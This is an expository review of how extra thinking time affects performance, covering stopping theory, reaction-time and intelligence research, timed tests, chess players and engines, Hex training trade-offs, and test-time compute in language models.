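On this view, knowing when to stop is part of thinking well, but speed is not. A slow brain can make perfect use of its limited time and still achieve less than a fast brain that wastes half its time. Speed can also affect which method suits a brain best, since a method that takes too long for a slow brain may be worthwhile for a fast one.

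Lieder and Griffiths report experiments in which people make a series of judgements and earn points for correct ones. The best boundary is the one that earns the most points per unit of time, but people set theirs higher and gather more evidence than they should. In the drift-diffusion model with $v = s = 1$ and a pause of five time units after each judgement, a boundary of 1 yields about 15.3 correct answers per 100 units of time. With a boundary of 2, a larger share of the answers is correct, but each judgement takes longer, so the yield falls to about 14.2.

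Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from using optimal behaviour as a research method to claiming that people are optimal. In their response, Lieder and Griffiths describe the approach as a methodological advance, and they had written in the original article that it was too early to know how resource-rational people are. The distinction matters because researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming a suitable cost. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that every finite boundary in their models is optimal for some cost of time. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of people's cost of time before they can conclude from decision times that people stop at the right moment.

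### The time it takes to decide how long to think

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. A mind that first had to check whether this work was worthwhile, then whether the check was worthwhile, and so on, would never get to the problem. Horvitz concluded that programs need fixed limits on such reasoning to avoid this infinite regress, and that these limits have to be found by experience or rules of thumb.

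Dean and Boddy treat the time spent scheduling thinking as negligible, which is reasonable when the robot has few objects to deal with. Horvitz and Breese include this time as a small constant, because their program only has to put a few numbers into a formula. They also let the program spend time planning how to solve a problem. If the aim is to finish as soon as possible, the program should stop planning when another second of planning would save less than a second of work.

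For example, suppose a job takes $100/(1+t)$ minutes after $t$ minutes of planning. With no planning it takes 100 minutes. Nine minutes of planning reduce the work to 10 minutes, for a total of 19. Ten more minutes of planning would save only 5 minutes of work, so the total would rise to 24.

Finding the best sequence of computations generally takes far too long. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that an imperfect rule for choosing computations can still do better than either not reasoning about the choice or trying to make it perfectly. Lieder and Griffiths think that people mostly avoid the problem by using simple rules that evolution and learning have given them for common situations. Those rules may fail in very unfamiliar situations, such as suddenly thinking a thousand times faster.

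### What the models assume

All these calculations require an estimate of what more thought will achieve. A hospital program can learn this from thousands of similar cases, but a mathematician working on an unsolved problem has no comparable record, so her 20% chance of success in the next ten minutes would be a guess. The calculations also assume that someone has already formulated the problem. Horvitz points out that no formal theory covers how to do this, although a better formulation can be worth more than any amount of further calculation.

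Dean and Boddy assume that more deliberation never makes an answer worse, and that the robot gains nothing by coordinating its responses to different events. Neither assumption fits a scientist, because she can talk herself into a bad theory by thinking longer, and her work on one question often helps with another.

In the basic drift-diffusion model, accuracy can also get as close to 100% as one likes, provided the evidence drifts even slightly towards the right answer and the boundary is high enough. If a mind's methods produce no useful evidence, the drift is zero and accuracy stays at 50% however long it thinks. If its methods are misleading, the drift is negative, and setting a more cautious, higher boundary lowers accuracy. With $v = -1$ and $s = 1$, accuracy falls from 27% at a boundary of 0.5 to 12% at 1 and 2% at 2.

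## Studies of people: mental speed, time limits and second thoughts

Psychologists can compare naturally quick people with slow ones, or change how long people have to answer. People with high intelligence scores react faster than others in simple tasks, but they often take longer over hard problems.

### Quick reactions and test scores

Francis Galton looked for a link between reaction times and mental ability in the late 19th century, but his measurements were too imprecise to reveal one. Later researchers found it many times. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, give the range of correlations in that review. It runs from −0.22 for simple reaction time, where people press a button as soon as a signal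 appears, to −0.40 for tasks with eight possible responses. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and −1 a perfect one. The sign is negative because quick people have short reaction times.)

Der and Deary's data come from 2,196 people in and around Glasgow, in three groups aged about 30, 50 and 69. In the simple task, participants pressed a button whenever a zero appeared on a small screen. In the choice task, one of four digits appeared and they pressed the matching button. They also took a 65-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning.

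| Age | Simple reaction time | Correlation with test score | Four-choice reaction time | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 290 ms | −0.27 | 539 ms | −0.44 |
| 50 | 318 ms | −0.30 | 623 ms | −0.47 |
| 69 | 354 ms | −0.32 | 729 ms | −0.53 |

A correlation of −0.47 still allows many exceptions. If both measures follow bell curves, the quicker of two randomly chosen 50-year-olds has the higher test score about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People whose choice reactions are 93 milliseconds faster than average, which is one standard deviation in this group, would on average score 5 to 6 points higher than the group as a whole. Scores among people with the same reaction time would still vary almost as much as scores in the whole group.

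Mixing ages makes the link look stronger. When Der and Deary combined their three groups, the correlation for choice reactions was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. Older people are slower and also score lower, so part of this correlation reflects age. Adjusting for age weakened it to −0.49.

Another measure, inspection time, is the shortest time for which a person must see two lines to tell reliably which is longer. People can take as long as they like to answer, so the measure does not depend on how fast they can move. A psychology blog post, *SPEED OF INFORMATION PROCESSING* (2011), cites two reviews from the 1980s that put the correlation between inspection time and IQ at about −0.5. A correlation that strong would mean inspection time accounts for a quarter of the variation in IQ scores.

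### Which part of a reaction goes with intelligence

Each reaction time includes the time to see the signal, choose a response and move a finger. If only some of these times correlate with intelligence, the others weaken the overall correlation.

People's slowest reactions are more closely related to mental ability than their fastest. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combines 19 studies with 3,767 participants. The correlation between reaction time and mental ability was −0.18 for people's fastest responses, −0.28 for their average ones and −0.33 for their slowest. If intelligence depended mainly on a basic speed limit of the brain, the fastest responses should have the strongest correlation, since they contain the fewest lapses and hesitations.

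*Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020) reviews attempts to separate the stages of a reaction. Some researchers fit the drift-diffusion model to each person's reaction times. In several of these studies, the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up, correlated with intelligence at 0.60 to 0.90. More intelligent people were no faster at taking in the signal or pressing the key. Other researchers time the brain's electrical responses. In one such study, the timing of responses linked to evaluating a stimulus, updating memory and choosing an action explained about 80% of the differences in intelligence. Highly intelligent people had no advantage in the earlier, sensory responses.

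A higher drift rate can come from better evidence as well as from faster thinking. Researchers usually fix the size of the noise when they fit the model, so a brain that ran the same process twice as fast would appear to have a drift rate 41% higher and a boundary 29% lower. It would also take half as long to see the signal and move the finger. A brain that extracted better evidence at the same speed would show only the higher drift rate. According to Schubert and Frischkorn, drift rate is the only one of these measures that is consistently related to cognitive ability. That pattern fits the explanation based on better evidence more closely than the one based on speed, although boundaries vary so much from task to task that a small difference could go unnoticed.

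### Whether speed makes people more intelligent

The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought that processing speed might reflect basic differences between nervous systems and so underlie general intelligence. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, describes one possible mechanism, in which faster people finish using information before it fades from working memory.

Suppose a thinker forgets a partial result after 20 seconds but needs 30 seconds to work out a second result to combine with it. She can never combine the two in her head, however long she has. Someone who thinks twice as fast but forgets at the same rate needs only 15 seconds, so she can solve a problem that the slower thinker never could. But if she also forgets twice as fast, she loses the first result after 10 seconds and cannot combine them either. The sped-up minds that Bostrom and Vinge imagined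 would run faster in every respect, including forgetting. So even if quickness makes some people more intelligent than others, speeding up a whole mind would not necessarily let it solve problems it could never solve before.

The evidence that speed has any such effect is mixed. Schubert and Frischkorn cite studies that followed children over time, in which differences in the brain's wiring were followed by changes in processing speed, then in working memory, then in reasoning. But speeding people up with nicotine did not improve their intelligence scores. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, add that people who train their processing speed do not get better at tasks they have not practised.

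Speed and intelligence could also go together because both depend on something else, such as health. Schirner and colleagues cite research in which slow reactions predicted death better than high blood pressure or obesity did. Reaction time may therefore partly measure general health, and poor health could both slow people's reactions and lower their test scores.

### Speed tests and power tests

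In a speed test, such as crossing out every letter "e" on a page, nearly everyone would get every item right with enough time. A power test has no time limit and includes problems that some people cannot solve however long they try. A common example is Raven's matrices, in which each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing. The person must work out the pattern and choose the figure that completes it. Gonthier quotes a comparison of timing this test to putting a time limit on a high jump in which everyone must start at the lowest bar. The best jumpers would run out of time before showing how high they can jump.

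Most intelligence tests in practice measure a mixture of speed and the ability to solve hard problems. Der and Deary's participants had ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each, so some of the correlation between test scores and reaction time may come from the time limit.

Statisticians can estimate speed and ability separately if they record how long each answer takes. A simple model of this kind has one equation for whether an answer is correct and another for the time $T$ it takes:

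$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}, \qquad \ln T = \beta - \tau + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $\tau$ is the person's speed, $\beta$ is how much time the question tends to take, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. A question such as a long addition can take a lot of time without being hard, and people who work quickly don't necessarily have high ability.

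Suppose a test has 30 equally difficult questions. Ruth takes about 20 seconds on each and gets 73% of them right. Sam takes 40 seconds and gets 88% right. With no time limit, Ruth scores about 22 and Sam about 26. With a ten-minute limit, Ruth still scores about 22, but Sam reaches only 15 questions and scores about 13. The model rates Sam's ability higher in both cases, because it estimates his ability from the questions he reached and accounts for his slowness separately.

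Sam's $\theta$ measures how well he does at his own pace, so it can't be used to predict how well he would do at Ruth's pace. The model also treats each person's pace and ability as constant throughout the test, but a visible clock may change both.

### How much of the link comes from time limits

If intelligence tests reward speed, the correlation between speed and intelligence could largely come from the test format. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) examined this in 200 people aged 17 to 30. They took a reasoning test in four parts, with three or four minutes for each. They also did a reaction task in which a plus sign appeared in one, two or four possible places, and their average reaction times were 263, 321 and 402 milliseconds respectively.

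The correlation between reaction time and reasoning was −0.42. Borter and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate reasoning ability from the effect of running out of time, which should grow towards the end of each part of the test. The correlation fell to −0.32, and the variation that speed and reasoning share fell from about 18% to 10%. The time limit therefore accounts for only part of the link.

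They also split reaction time into a basic part, which was the same in all three versions of the task, and a part that grew with the number of possible places. Once they had removed the effect of the time limit, reasoning was almost unrelated to the basic part (−0.07) but correlated −0.48 with the part that grew. The effect of running out of time correlated −0.29 with the basic part and −0.02 with the part that grew. Basic quickness seems to help people get through a timed test, while reasoning ability is related to how well they handle extra choices.

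Everyone in the study had the same time limits, so the separation depends on the statistical model being right. Borter and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness, or learning the rules during the test, could also affect later questions more than earlier ones. Earlier studies that compared timed and untimed tests had conflicting results. In 1986, Vernon and Kantor gave half of their participants timed tests and the other half untimed tests. The link with mental speed was slightly stronger for the untimed tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2002, Wilhelm and Schulze gave both kinds of test to the same 367 people and found a weaker link for the untimed tests. In both studies, however, people who did well without a time limit also tended to be quick.

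### Raven's matrices with and without a clock

Gonthier randomly assigned 295 French students to take 18 of Raven's advanced matrices with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. A previous study had suggested that 20 minutes was enough for almost everyone. Students in the timed groups could see how much time they had left.

| | No limit | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
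| Average score out of 18 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Average time used | 11.9 min | 10.1 min | 8.0 min |
| Average time on the opening problem | 30 s | 21 s | 21 s |
| Average confidence in answers | 63% | 56% | 52% |

The 20-minute limit lowered scores even though hardly anyone needed more time. Students in that group reached all but 0.2% of the problems and finished with about half their time left. They could not know how hard the later problems would be, so they hurried from the start. Scores fell further when the limit was 10 minutes, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

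Time pressure also seems to have changed how the students worked. Under the 10-minute limit, they were less likely to report using the more effective method, which is to imagine the missing figure before looking at the possible answers. They did not report checking the answers one by one more often, so Gonthier suspects that they guessed more. A deadline may therefore lower the quality of thinking as well as the number of steps.

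Gonthier also found that students under pressure were less accurate even when they spent the same time on a problem as students without a limit. This supports the idea that pressure does harm beyond making people hurry, but it is weaker evidence than the difference in average scores. Random assignment made the three groups comparable overall, but students who take 40 seconds in a hurried group may differ from those who take 40 seconds in a relaxed one.

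With no time limit, students who scored higher on the matrices took longer. Those two standard deviations above the average spent about 26 seconds more on each problem than those two standard deviations below it. The difference was 22 seconds with the 20-minute limit and 8 seconds with the 10-minute limit. Almost all of the difference came from the harder problems, where high scorers slowed down when they had time.

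Some of this is circular, because Gonthier measured ability by the score on the same test. A student who perseveres with a hard problem and solves it counts as more able for that reason. A separate test of working memory avoids this circularity. Students with large working memories took about 10 seconds longer per problem than those with small ones when there was no time limit, and 2 seconds less with a 10-minute limit.

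Losing that extra time did not narrow the gap in scores between more and less able students. It also did not reduce accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones, although students cut their time on hard problems the most. On the seventeenth problem, they spent an average of 73 seconds with no limit and 42 seconds with the 10-minute limit. Gonthier's explanation is that returns diminish, so the last half-minute on a very hard problem adds little.

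### Taking longer over hard problems

Schirner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger group, using data from 1,176 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a study of brain connections. The participants solved up to 24 increasingly hard matrix problems with no time limit and took two tests of processing speed.

People with higher general intelligence did better on both speed tests, as in earlier research. But people who solved more matrix problems took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72 between the number solved and the typical time. This figure could be misleading because the test ended after five wrong answers in a row, so low scorers might have had short average times only because they never reached the hard problems.

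To check this, Schirner and colleagues compared the times on each problem separately. More intelligent people reached the correct answer faster on the first eight problems but took longer on the remaining sixteen, so they could look quick or slow depending on the difficulty of the problem.

Lucky guesses might explain part of the reversal, since the comparison used only correct answers. Suppose that 5 out of 100 low scorers can solve a hard problem and the other 95 guess among five options. About 19 of them will guess right, so most of the group's correct answers will be guesses, which may take very little time. Among high scorers, many more of the correct answers would come from solving the problem. Gonthier's result is less open to this objection, because its average times included wrong answers too.

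To explain the pattern, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of the brains of 650 of the participants. Each model had 379 regions, and the researchers adjusted the connections between them until the simulated activity matched that person's brain scans. They then linked each model to a small simulated circuit that chooses between two options. Models of people who had solved more problems tended to make fewer mistakes and take longer to decide. In the simulations, the circuit had more time to collect evidence when brain regions were more in step, while less synchrony made it decide too early.

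This is a possible mechanism, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the behavioural evidence. The simulated circuit chose between two options and did not solve matrix problems. Schirner and colleagues note that the models have thousands of parameters and that many other mechanisms might fit the same data. The strongest correlations came from group averages. Across individuals, the correlation between overall brain connectivity and time taken on correct answers was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Connectivity had essentially no correlation with general intelligence.

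### What more time would do for one person

None of these correlations shows what would happen if a slow solver hurried or a quick one took longer. The theory of when to stop thinking suggests why able people might persist. Suppose another minute on a hard problem would give one person a 20% chance of solving it and another a 2% chance. The first has good reason to continue and the second to move on, so their times would correlate with ability. But the second person would be stopping early because her chances were low, and making her stay another minute would add only two percentage points to them.

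Differences between people, like differences in question difficulty, can make extra time look harmful. If a weak solver needs 40 seconds for a problem that takes a strong solver 10, stopping the weak solver after 10 seconds would only make her do worse.

Two-response experiments come closer to measuring what deliberation adds. People answer a problem quickly under pressure, then reconsider it with more time. If 30 of 100 people are right at first and 40 are right at the end, the net gain is 10 percentage points. This could mean that 14 people corrected a mistake and 4 abandoned a right answer. In that case, 26 of the final 40 had already been right in their quick answer, so most of the correct final answers did not depend on the extra time. The design has its own bias, because people may stick to an answer once they have given it. Comparing them with people who answer only once, without a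 time limit, can show how large that bias is.

Extra time in an exam can help some people more than others. If Ruth and Sam get 20 minutes instead of 10, Ruth's score stays at 22 while Sam's rises from 13 to 26. If a school gives extra time only to students who struggle to finish, comparing their marks with everyone else's would not show how much the extra time helped, because the two groups already differed. Gonthier's experiment avoided that problem. Students with 20 minutes scored 0.7 points higher on average than students with 10, and students with no time limit scored another 1.3 points higher. Removing the time pressure may have helped these students more than doubling their time.

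Even with unlimited time, people do not keep working for long. The students without a time limit stopped after 12 minutes on average, with more than seven of the 18 problems wrong, and the slowest stopped after 30 minutes. These students spent 73 seconds on the seventeenth problem but only 45 on the last, which Gonthier takes as a sign that they were giving up. Their scores therefore measure what people achieve when they choose when to stop, which may be well below what they could achieve if they kept trying.

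## Chess and other games, where thinking time is recorded

Chess players also decide when to stop thinking, but a clock records how long they spend on each move. Sigman, Etchemendy and colleagues (2010) point out in *Response time distributions in rapid chess* that a player makes around 40 decisions in a game within a fixed total time, and that a chess program can evaluate each one. Many players also compete under several time limits, so researchers can compare the same player's fast and slow games.

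The programs that grade moves, called engines, play far better than people. In 2021 the engine Stockfish 14 had a rating of about 3,544, while the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, had 2,856. Both numbers come from the Elo system, in which a player who is $d$ points ahead of an opponent can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. If engine and human ratings were on exactly the same scale, Stockfish could expect about 98% against Carlsen.

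### Why slow moves are often worse

Sunde and colleagues studied 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games played between 2014 and 2017. Every player had a rating of at least 2,500 and at least two hours of thinking time. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often prepare at home and memorise. They used the chess engine Stockfish 14 to search every later position to a depth of 24 moves, and checked whether the player had chosen the move the engine ranked best. Players chose that move 57% of the time, and spent an average of 2.7 minutes on a move.

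Among one player's moves in a single game, each extra minute spent on a move went with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of finding the best one. Some positions are harder than others, so Sunde and colleagues adjusted for how many positions the engine had to examine and how far the best move was ahead of the second best. They also adjusted for the time left on the clock. With these adjustments, the figure fell to 1.6 points. Slower moves were also worse when the researchers graded each move by how much it gave away, so the result does not depend on counting every move except the best one as a failure.

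Sunde and colleagues attribute this to the selection problem. Longer thought does improve a move, but players stop early when a position is clear or they happen to understand it quickly, so the slowest moves come mostly from positions they found difficult.

The effect of the time left on the clock is harder to interpret. Players with more time left spent longer on each move, about six seconds for every extra minute, and their moves were slightly worse on average. But among moves that took equally long, players with an extra half-hour on the clock were about 2 percentage points more likely to find the best move. Sunde and colleagues suggest that players short of time settle for weaker evidence and may also suffer from stress. Differences in the difficulty of the positions could also explain some of this. Someone who spends five minutes on a move with only ten minutes left is probably facing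 a harder position than someone who spends five minutes with an hour left, and the engine's measures may not fully capture that difference.

A 2016 study by Ashton Anderson and colleagues used positions with so few pieces that databases list the result of perfect play, so it didn't have to rely on an engine's judgement. Kirby reports in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, a forum summary of the study, that blunders were again more common on moves that took longer. Collins writes in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* that the difficulty of a position could predict errors better than the player's skill or the time available.

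Players also seem to have some idea of where thought will help. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed about 12.5 million online games. For each position, they defined the benefit of thinking as the difference in the player's chance of winning between Stockfish's top move after a very shallow search and its top move after a deep one. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when the benefit was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. The link between benefit and thinking time was closer for stronger players.

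Players even spent longer when a deeper search could plausibly have changed the move but did not. They seem to decide how long to think based on what they could know beforehand, as they should under the theory of the value of computation.

### The same players with less time

Comparing the same players under different time limits reduces the selection problem. In 2003, the psychologists Chabris and Hearst compared classical games between top grandmasters, played at about three minutes a move, with rapid games between the same players at the Monaco tournament, played at less than thirty seconds a move. They counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than an engine's choice. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, reports that they found 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the classical games and 6.85 in the rapid ones. At those rates,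 a grandmaster would average 0.20 blunders over 40 moves in classical games and 0.27 in rapid ones.

Chabris and Hearst called the loss of quality substantial and took it as evidence that searching ahead is important in expert chess. The players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders, and Gobet disagreed, arguing that the increase would have been larger if their skill depended mainly on search. He attributes most of their skill to pattern recognition, the ability to see at a glance which moves suit a familiar arrangement of pieces.

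Gobet's argument works only if losing five sixths of the search means losing a similar share of its value, but a search tree grows exponentially with depth. A player who considers three moves at every turn loses less than two turns of depth when her time falls to a sixth, because two turns multiply the number of positions by $3^2 = 9$. A modest rise in blunders is therefore compatible with search being important. Gobet's doubts about the measurements are stronger, because the engine detected only gross mistakes, while top players often lose by accumulating small ones, and a few players may have made most of the blunders.

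Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the same rapid games with a stronger engine and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves, compared with 5.84 in rapid games from 2002 to 2007. Their main explanation is that the World Chess Federation shortened the time limits of most tournaments from 2000, so players had learned to manage with less time. The later players also had higher ratings. If practice caused part of the improvement, the harm from a short time limit depends on whether people are used to it.

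Experiments can also track how a player's choice changes during a single decision. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players up to five minutes to think about a position and compared the first move they proposed with their final choice. Stronger players proposed better first moves, but in complex positions players at every level tended to improve on their own first proposals. Russek and colleagues count this among five studies in which both experts and novices made better moves with more time. However, a first proposal may be worse than a move played in a hurry, because a player who knows she has five minutes can start with a careless idea.

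Players also depend on extra time more in some kinds of position than in others. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared fast choices with considered ones in three groups of players. The less skilled players had more trouble with tactics, where a few exact moves decide the outcome, than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. A tactical idea can fail because the player overlooked a single reply, so calculation can correct more mistakes in tactics than in strategy.

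### Doubling an engine's search

An experimenter can change how much a chess engine searches and leave everything else the same. Search is usually measured in nodes, the positions that the engine examines before it moves. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a hobbyist's test, ran Stockfish 13 in more than 110,000 games, with limits from one node to 256 million nodes per move. Fewer than 1,000 nodes were enough to beat a good club player, and fewer than 100,000 were enough to beat an opponent as strong as the best humans. Each doubling of the limit added less playing strength than the one before, until further doublings added almost none. The results at the top of the range are the least certain, because the test included only a few hundred games at the highest limit.

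The same test shows how much search a better judgement of positions can replace. Stockfish 13 could evaluate positions with either a neural network or older, hand-written rules. In large searches, the version with the network was as strong as the version with hand-written rules when the latter searched sixteen times as many nodes. At 64 million nodes, the difference was about 100 rating points. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling was worth about 25 points in searches of that size, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 54%. But the network took about twice as long per node, which reduced its advantage to 50 or 60 points when both versions had the same time.

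These results date from 2021, and engines have improved since. In a computer-chess forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass estimates that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 Elo points but adds almost nothing for today's top engines. The estimate is informed but not based on measurements, though it continues the trend in the Stockfish test.

A reply in the same thread suggests one reason, which is that an engine has fewer and fewer chances per second to change its chosen move. Suppose each extra level of depth takes twice as long as the last. An engine that completes one level at one minute then completes the next at two minutes and the third at four. This explains why each extra minute adds less, but every doubling of time still adds one level. For the gain per doubling to shrink as well, new levels must change the chosen move less often,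 or the changes must matter less to the result.

Draws are one reason better moves may stop affecting results. In *Doubling of time control*, another forum discussion, Laskos extrapolated from games the engine Komodo played against itself. He estimated that at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, all of its games would be draws and doubling the time would add nothing. He later described some of his general claims about such trends as too sweeping. Ratings measure only results, so a flat rating curve can hide improvement in the moves. If twice the time turned two draws in every hundred games into wins, the engine would gain about 7 points, even if it also found better moves in many of the games that were still drawn.

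Ratings can also exaggerate the value of search when they come from games between an engine and a copy of itself that searches less. Both have the same knowledge and blind spots, so the deeper search is well suited to finding the copy's mistakes. The same extra search might help less against a different opponent.

### Training in exchange for thinking

A program can also improve by training for longer before the game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much thinking during the game this training can replace. In Hex, the game he used, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so Jones could measure how far his own programs were from perfect play.

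He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network learns to suggest the better moves directly. Once a program had started to improve, ten times as much training computation added about 500 rating points. A program with twice the training computation of its opponent won about two thirds of their games.

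Jones notes that a simple contest has the same odds. If one player draws 200 random numbers and the other draws 100, the player with 200 has the highest number two thirds of the time. Each Hex program might therefore have a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, with the better strategy winning. Jones says the matching odds could be a coincidence.

In training, all his programs searched 64 nodes per move. He then took finished networks for the nine-by-nine board and let them search between 1 and 512 nodes. Playing strength followed an S-shaped curve, in which extra nodes helped most in the middle and least at the ends. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to the early part of the curve for one of these networks and accurately predicted the rest, including where it would flatten.

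Jones then asked how much search a program needs to reach a given strength after different amounts of training. For every tenfold increase in training computation, it needed about fifteen times less computation per move. If $C$ is the training computation and $N$ the thinking computation per move, programs of equal strength lie roughly on the curve

$$N \propto C^{-1.18},$$

because $10^{1.18} \approx 15$. By this rule, a program with 200 times the training could match another program's 512-node search with a single node. The trade ends there, since a program cannot search less than one node.

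Jones was surprised that thinking and training could replace each other so easily, because he had expected thinking to take much less computation than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation is that thinking has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions that might come up.

The better choice therefore depends on how often the program will play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training takes 1,000 units of computation and thinking takes 1.5 units per move. Using 10,000 units for training instead would reduce thinking to 0.1 units per move, a saving of 1.4. After about 6,400 moves, the savings would make up for the extra 9,000 units of training. Thinking for longer would use less computation overall for a single game, while training more would use less for a million games. Companies that build language models face a similar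 choice.

The exact rate applies only to Jones's programs on one small board. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength grew with training computation at similar rates in Connect Four and Pentago, but that these rates differed from the rate in Hex. The difference could come from the games themselves or from the design of the networks.

The time a well-trained network takes to choose a one-node move doesn't include the earlier work of training, which consisted largely of searching positions and storing what the searches found. Similarly, the time someone takes to recall an answer from a memorised multiplication table doesn't include the work of learning it.

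### A weak player with time and a strong one with seconds

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess players of different strengths the same positions to think about. Gobet reports that, in de Groot's judgement, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. De Groot found that the best players noticed promising moves much earlier than weaker experts did, but did not consider many more moves. When Gobet repeated the experiment decades later, he found more differences between masters and weak players, some of which pointed to better search and others to better pattern recognition.

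Garry Kasparov played exhibition matches against four to eight members of a national team at once, which left him much less time for each move than in a tournament. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that he played only slightly below his usual rating. Gobet later gave Kasparov's median performance as 2,682, far above the 2,500 that the grandmaster title requires. His results varied between matches, though, and the middle half of them spanned about 200 points.

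A player who does well at high speed may still be calculating. In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, an average of 7.5 seconds per move in a 40-move game. Players who do well in speed chess also tend to do well at the normal pace, which some researchers took as evidence that skill is mostly recognition. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes the assumption that speed chess leaves no time to calculate, and concludes that stronger players calculate more accurately.

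The engine Lc0 is a purer example of skill without search. The hobbyist's test limited it to one node per move, so it played its network's first choice of move without examining any replies. Its rating was still above 2,200, high enough to challenge a human master. With 100 nodes per move, its rating rose to about 3,000, higher than any human's.

A weak human player would find it hard to close such gaps even with unlimited time. In the positions that Sunde and colleagues studied, players had an average of 30 legal moves. Checking every sequence of three moves by each side would mean examining $30^6$, or 729 million, final positions. At one per second, without sleep, this would take 23 years, and the player would also have to remember the results. A strong player ignores nearly all of these sequences because she recognises which few deserve attention. Extra time therefore helps her more, because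 she spends it on better candidate moves.

Unlike the amateur, a program with poor judgement can examine millions of nodes without forgetting any of them. The older version of Stockfish made up for its weaker evaluation by searching sixteen times as much. With unlimited time and memory, such a program could search the whole game. Speed can make up for poor judgement here because the program has a method that is certain to work eventually, whereas the amateur has no such method that she can carry out in her head.

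### Why games favour extra thought

The rules of chess are complete and known in advance, so a player can work out what would happen after a sacrifice by thought alone. She doesn't know which move her opponent will choose, but she can list every legal one. A chemist who wonders whether a compound will dissolve has to try it. If her understanding of the compound is wrong, thinking for longer may only make her more confident in a wrong answer.

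A chess engine also always has another line to examine until it has searched to the end of the game, and it can generate that line automatically from the rules. Someone working on an unsolved problem may have no list of approaches to try, and another hour may produce only variations on ideas that have already failed. Games also have an agreed way to tell whether the extra work helped, while a scientist may not learn for years whether a new theory is better than the old one.

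Jones found that playing strength rose with computation without the sudden jumps that discovering a key insight might cause. He warns that this smoothness could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. In a field where progress depends on a rare new idea, performance might stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply, and measurements from board games would not predict the rise.

In one respect, games leave less room for extra thought to help, because no player can improve on perfect play. Jones's programs reached perfect play on the nine-by-nine Hex board after just under three hours of training on a single graphics card.

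## Language models given more computation to think

Companies that build language models can train a model for longer or let it compute for longer before it answers, as Jones could with his Hex programs. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question.

### How extra computation becomes a better answer

The simplest method is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of this reasoning. When their model was about to stop too soon, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" was added, it went through the word again and counted three. To cut the reasoning short, they inserted the end marker, and the model had to answer with what it had worked out so far.

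A program can also have a language model answer the same question many times. The answers can differ because the model usually picks each token partly at random. The program then takes the most common answer or uses a checker to choose one. Some checkers are exact, such as software that verifies formal proofs, while others are models trained to estimate which answers are right. The attempts can all run at once, but the model can't use the mistakes in one attempt to improve another.

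In search, a program scores attempts before they are complete. In a version that Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, a model might write 16 possible first steps for a maths problem. A scoring model estimates how likely each one is to lead to a correct answer. The program keeps the best four, has the model write four continuations of each, and scores the resulting 16 again. This avoids using computation on unpromising beginnings. But if the search discards every beginning that leads to the right answer, no later computation can recover it, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*.

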